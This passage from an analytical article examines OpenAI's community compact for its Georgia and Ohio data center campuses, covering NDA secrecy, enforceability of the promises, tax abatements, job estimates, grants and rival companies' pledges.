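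Both versions still let OpenAI protect security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". A company comparing three counties could easily regard its interest in each as competitively sensitive, and if OpenAI does, residents might still hear about a campus only once the deal is done. A deadline would help them more, such as a rule that the company must identify itself before a county votes on land or tax breaks. Counties don't need OpenAI's permission for this, since they can set their own disclosure rules and refuse to sign NDAs.

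Effingham County also shows how much can stay private without an NDA. *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (The Current GA, 2026) reports that Brandt Herndon, who runs the county's industrial development authority, spoke to OpenAI by video several times a week, and that officials took care not to put many details on paper. That left residents fewer documents to request under public records law. OpenAI was negotiating separately with Georgia Power and the landowner, and two officials said the county had no access to those talks. The Effingham Herald reports that the development authority approved a tax break for OpenAI the evening before the public announcement.

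Details remained scarce after the announcement. That same week, officials in two other Georgia counties, Troup and Clayton, gave the state estimates of tax revenue, daily water demand and traffic for their data centers. The filing for OpenAI's campus had much less, according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances next step is state evaluation* (2026). County manager Tim Callanan said detailed planning couldn't begin until there was an agreement. That is reasonable, but it means the county committed itself before it could tell residents what the campus would involve. To keep its promise of early consultation, OpenAI will have to give residents those details before a county commits.

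OpenAI isn't unusual in this respect. A South Carolina county approved a $2.4 billion data center during a winter storm, without most residents knowing. Truthout's *Amid the Winter Storm, a Rural South Carolina County Quietly Approved* quotes a critic who calls secrecy agreements and early tax deals standard practice. If OpenAI reads its exceptions narrowly, it will be more open than much of the industry.

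### Which sites the promises reach

OpenAI will own only the 3.2 GW campus in Effingham County, about 14% of the roughly 22.5 GW planned at its main American sites. It announced that campus before the compact, but has not yet built it and plans to write a Georgia Community Compact after consulting residents, according to Data Centre Magazine's *How a 3.2GW AI Campus in Georgia is Community-First*. Effingham County therefore seems to be covered.

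Communities with partner-owned sites still have the January pledge of a plan for every Stargate site, but OpenAI relied on its partners to keep much of it. In Wisconsin, Oracle and Vantage were to underwrite all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate and spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration. In Michigan, the project was to finance a new battery. In Texas, SB Energy planned to build generation and storage to supply most of the Milam County campus's power. The Wisconsin and Texas promises are substantial, but residents who want to enforce them will have to deal mainly with Vantage, Oracle or SB Energy.

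SB Energy will build, own and operate the Pike County campus, so the national compact, as worded, doesn't cover it. But OpenAI has promised a separate Ohio Community Compact and published its principles in August. SB Energy will pay for grid upgrades and new transmission lines, the cooling system will recirculate its water, and OpenAI will report each year on local hiring, investment, water and energy. OpenAI is the campus's only customer, so it could have written these terms into its lease. If it did, OpenAI could enforce them against SB Energy, but residents still couldn't.

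If OpenAI sells a campus, a local compact that doesn't bind later owners could lapse, even if OpenAI still operates the site. Companies often raise cash by selling a building and renting it back. OpenAI might do this if it runs short of money, because it needs at least another $100 billion by 2030 and a finished campus would be one of the few large assets it could sell. A local compact should therefore bind any later owner.

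OpenAI was still drafting both local compacts when it announced the two campuses this summer. The nearest thing to a signed compact in Pike County is SB Energy's own $40 million community agreement. SB Energy's project there also has a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions. Such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and often create few legal duties.

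### Who could take OpenAI to court

| Form of the promise | Who can enforce it | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Published pledge | Usually nobody, except perhaps someone who relied on it and lost money | Limited damages |
| Signed community agreement | Whoever signed it, such as a county or residents' group | Damages, a court order or a repayment set in the agreement |
| Tax abatement agreement | The authority that granted it | Loss or repayment of the tax break, if the agreement provides for this |
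| Zoning or permit condition | City, county or state agency, and sometimes neighbours | Fines, a halt to work or loss of the permit |
| Utility contract or tariff | The utility, supervised by the state commission | Payment, collateral or disconnection |

American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, but they make an exception when someone reasonably relied on the promise and was harmed as a result. A county that widened a road because OpenAI had promised to pay for it might have a case, while a resident who only read the compact and stayed in the area almost certainly wouldn't.

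OpenAI's annual reports may expose it to more legal risk than its promises do, because the reports will contain statements of fact. In 2002, California's Supreme Court allowed a false-advertising suit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. But California has since limited private individuals to bringing such suits only if they lost money or property. A neighbour in Georgia who found a false water figure in a report would probably have to persuade a public prosecutor to act.

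A signed agreement is much stronger, but how much stronger depends on who signs it. If only the county signs, residents have to hope officials will sue what may be the county's largest taxpayer. A residents' group that signs can sue for itself. The agreement should also set in advance what OpenAI owes for each failure, since it is very hard to prove what a missed hiring target cost a town.

Promises about the site itself work best as permit conditions. If a county makes a noise limit a condition of approval, its inspectors can enforce the limit without proving that anyone lost money. Callanan said in July that the closest examination would come when OpenAI submitted its formal site plans, so Effingham County may still be able to add some conditions. Promises about electricity costs belong in the utility contract. Georgia Power's agreement with OpenAI already protects households better than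 the compact does, because the utility can use it to collect money from OpenAI.

In Effingham County, OpenAI has also promised an annual public audit by an independent firm, according to *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. This goes further than its plan for Pike County, where the company plans to report on itself. But an auditor can only report that OpenAI broke a promise, not make it comply. To enforce the promises, the county would need a contract or permit that specifies the consequences of breaking them.

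### The tax break

Under its tax agreement with Effingham County, OpenAI will pay half the normal property tax for 15 years, at the 2026 tax rate, according to the Effingham Herald. Governments often make tax breaks depend on jobs or investment and reclaim the money if a company falls short. If the agreement has such terms, local officials could use them to enforce some of OpenAI's promises.

County officials say the arrangement will bring in more money than full taxation would. They argue that a campus this large would let the county and schools cut the tax rate for everyone, and OpenAI has given up its share of any such cut. OpenAI will pay half the 2026 rate on the value of its property, so based on the rate alone, the county collects more only if it would otherwise have cut the rate by more than half. This is possible because the campus would add so much taxable property. State aid to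 Georgia schools also falls as a county's taxable property grows, and the abatement may protect some of that aid. Officials could settle the argument by publishing the forecast they used.

Herndon said the development agreement didn't require the incentive. The authority offered it because of the project's size and what it expected to gain. OpenAI is expected to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local tax revenue. If most of this is property tax from the first 15 years, the abatement saves OpenAI a similar amount, which is several times the grants it has promised the county.

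### Jobs in Pike County

OpenAI expects the Pike County campus to create 35,000 construction jobs by 2032 and 2,500 long-term jobs. The long-term figure looks plausible. In a 2024 study, the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center building employs about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. If each building in Pike County supplies 103 MW to its computers, as at Abilene, 8 GW would take about 78 buildings. The 2,500 long-term jobs would average about 32 per building, fewer than the 50 in Virginia.

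This check is rough because AI equipment is packed more densely and needs replacing sooner, which adds work, while neighbouring buildings can share guards and repair crews, which reduces it. If chips last four years, the middle of Lehane's three-to-five-year range, workers will have to replace about 2 GW of computers every year once the campus is full. That supports his claim that the work will last, but travelling specialists might do much of it.

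The jobs will arrive only as the campus grows. At the same ratio, the first 800 MW would support roughly 250 jobs, and the other 2,250 will not come until new power plants and transmission lines are built. Pike County's labour force is only about 11,000 people, so many of the workers would have to come from elsewhere. The average salary of $80,000 could also hide a wide gap between the pay of engineers and security guards, so residents would learn more from a median.

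The construction figure is harder to interpret. If a "job" means one person working for one year, 35,000 jobs over six years come to an average workforce of about 5,800. If it means everyone who works on the site, even an electrician who stays for two months, the average could be far lower. OpenAI's annual report could clear this up by giving the hours worked and the share that went to local residents.

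### The grants

OpenAI has committed $80 million to Effingham County on top of its taxes. The sum includes $4.8 million to provide free school meals to all 14,000 students in the county, Sataua reports. That is about $343 per student, or $1.90 a day over a 180-day school year. This wouldn't cover breakfast and lunch, so federal meal funding presumably pays for the rest. If the grant has to last several years, the daily amount is lower.

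In Pike County, OpenAI will match SB Energy's $40 million, bringing the total to $80 million. The two companies have also announced a $6 million grant there, and Sataua reports that families had named childcare as a priority. If the $6 million comes out of the $80 million, the grant doesn't add to the total.

OpenAI puts the benefits for Pike County and Ohio at more than $160 million, but $84 million of this is credit for Codex, its own programming tool. About 844,000 students across the state can claim $100 each. The credits may be useful to students, but they cost OpenAI less than their face value and do little for people beside the site who aren't in college.

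Excluding the credits, each county gets $80 million, although the Pike County campus will be about three times as large. That is $25 million per gigawatt in Georgia and $8 million in Ohio. At Friar's figure of $10 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, 8 GW would bring in $80 million in about nine hours. These sums are large for rural counties but small enough that officials could reasonably have asked for more.

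### Rules for every developer

OpenAI published the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint with the compact, asking lawmakers to make some of its practices compulsory. CBINEWS reports that the proposals include limits on developers' NDAs, a duty to pay for electricity, and incentives for AI companies that reduce demand when the grid is under strain. The blueprint also argues that specialised equipment and repeated upgrades can support skilled workers and local suppliers for many years.

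Laws like these would solve much of the problem of scope. A rule on NDAs would apply to Oracle and SB Energy as well as OpenAI, so residents wouldn't need to know who owned the building. They would also stop one company from winning a site by offering the public less than its competitors. These are good reasons to support such laws even if OpenAI gains commercially.

OpenAI would probably gain. A noise study or a water plan costs about the same for a small project as for a large one, so it costs far more per megawatt at a small site. Collateral is a bigger obstacle for small developers. At Virginia's full rate, a developer with a 100 MW project would have to post $150 million, which a start-up may not have. The incentives for flexible demand would reward something OpenAI has already agreed to do in Georgia. But Google and Microsoft would gain more from the collateral rules, because they have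 strong credit ratings and OpenAI has none.

Lawmakers could scale the paperwork to the size of the project, but they shouldn't relax the financial guarantees for weak developers, who are the most likely to abandon a project. Whether a new law sets a minimum or a maximum matters more to residents. A state minimum would let Perry keep its noise rules, but a uniform standard that overrode local rules could leave some towns with less protection than they have now.

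### What rivals have promised

Microsoft announced its own "community-first" commitments in January, shortly before OpenAI's Stargate Community pledge. It promised to pay enough for power that its data centers wouldn't raise residents' bills, and to replenish more water than it used. It also said it wouldn't ask municipalities to cut their property taxes, whereas OpenAI accepted a 50% abatement in Effingham County. OpenAI has said that Microsoft's commitments apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for it, so a town hosting one of those could get better tax terms than a town hosting one of OpenAI's own.

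Anthropic followed in February with a promise to pay for grid upgrades and to cover price increases caused by its demand where new power plants weren't yet running. This addresses the gap in OpenAI's November wording, although someone would still have to estimate the increase. On the day OpenAI published its compact, Google said it would pay the full electricity costs of its new Wyoming data center and fund related grid upgrades, CBINEWS reports. Large AI companies now commonly promise to pay for their own power, so OpenAI's compact stands out more for what it offers on NDAs and public reporting.

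### Public relations after a defeat?

Critics have mostly attacked OpenAI's new name for its large data centers, "compute campuses". The brand strategist Allen Adamson told Fortune that "you can't rename your way out of a problem". He thinks rebranding works when it follows a better product, and that "campus" suggests a university to people who will get a warehouse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected residents to keep seeing something big and ugly that uses water and raises their bills.

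OpenAI replies that it had been working on the policies since August, Seetharaman reports, and the record supports this. That month Ruddarraju (2026), its technology chief for compute, signed a letter telling Governor Abbott that AI infrastructure should pay its own way, use water responsibly and operate transparently. OpenAI's August principles for Pike County already contained much of the compact. On 2 November, the day before the vote, OpenAI promised in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* to arrange for future campuses to use less power when the grid is under strain.

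OpenAI began work on the compact in August, so it didn't invent it in two days. But opposition had already started by then. Residents had protested in Effingham County in late July, and Abbott had ordered his audit on 3 August. OpenAI may well have been responding to opposition all along, and the election then gave it a reason to hurry. Lehane himself linked the compact to the election, writing on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that the company needed to "respond with concrete action".

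It is reasonable for a company to change its behaviour because people objected. Adamson's criticism applies better to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the day after the vote that the company needed to do a better job of communicating the benefits of data centers. Residents who fear higher bills need a guarantee more than an explanation. The compact offers a partial guarantee, and the local versions for Georgia and Ohio will show whether OpenAI is willing to sign it.
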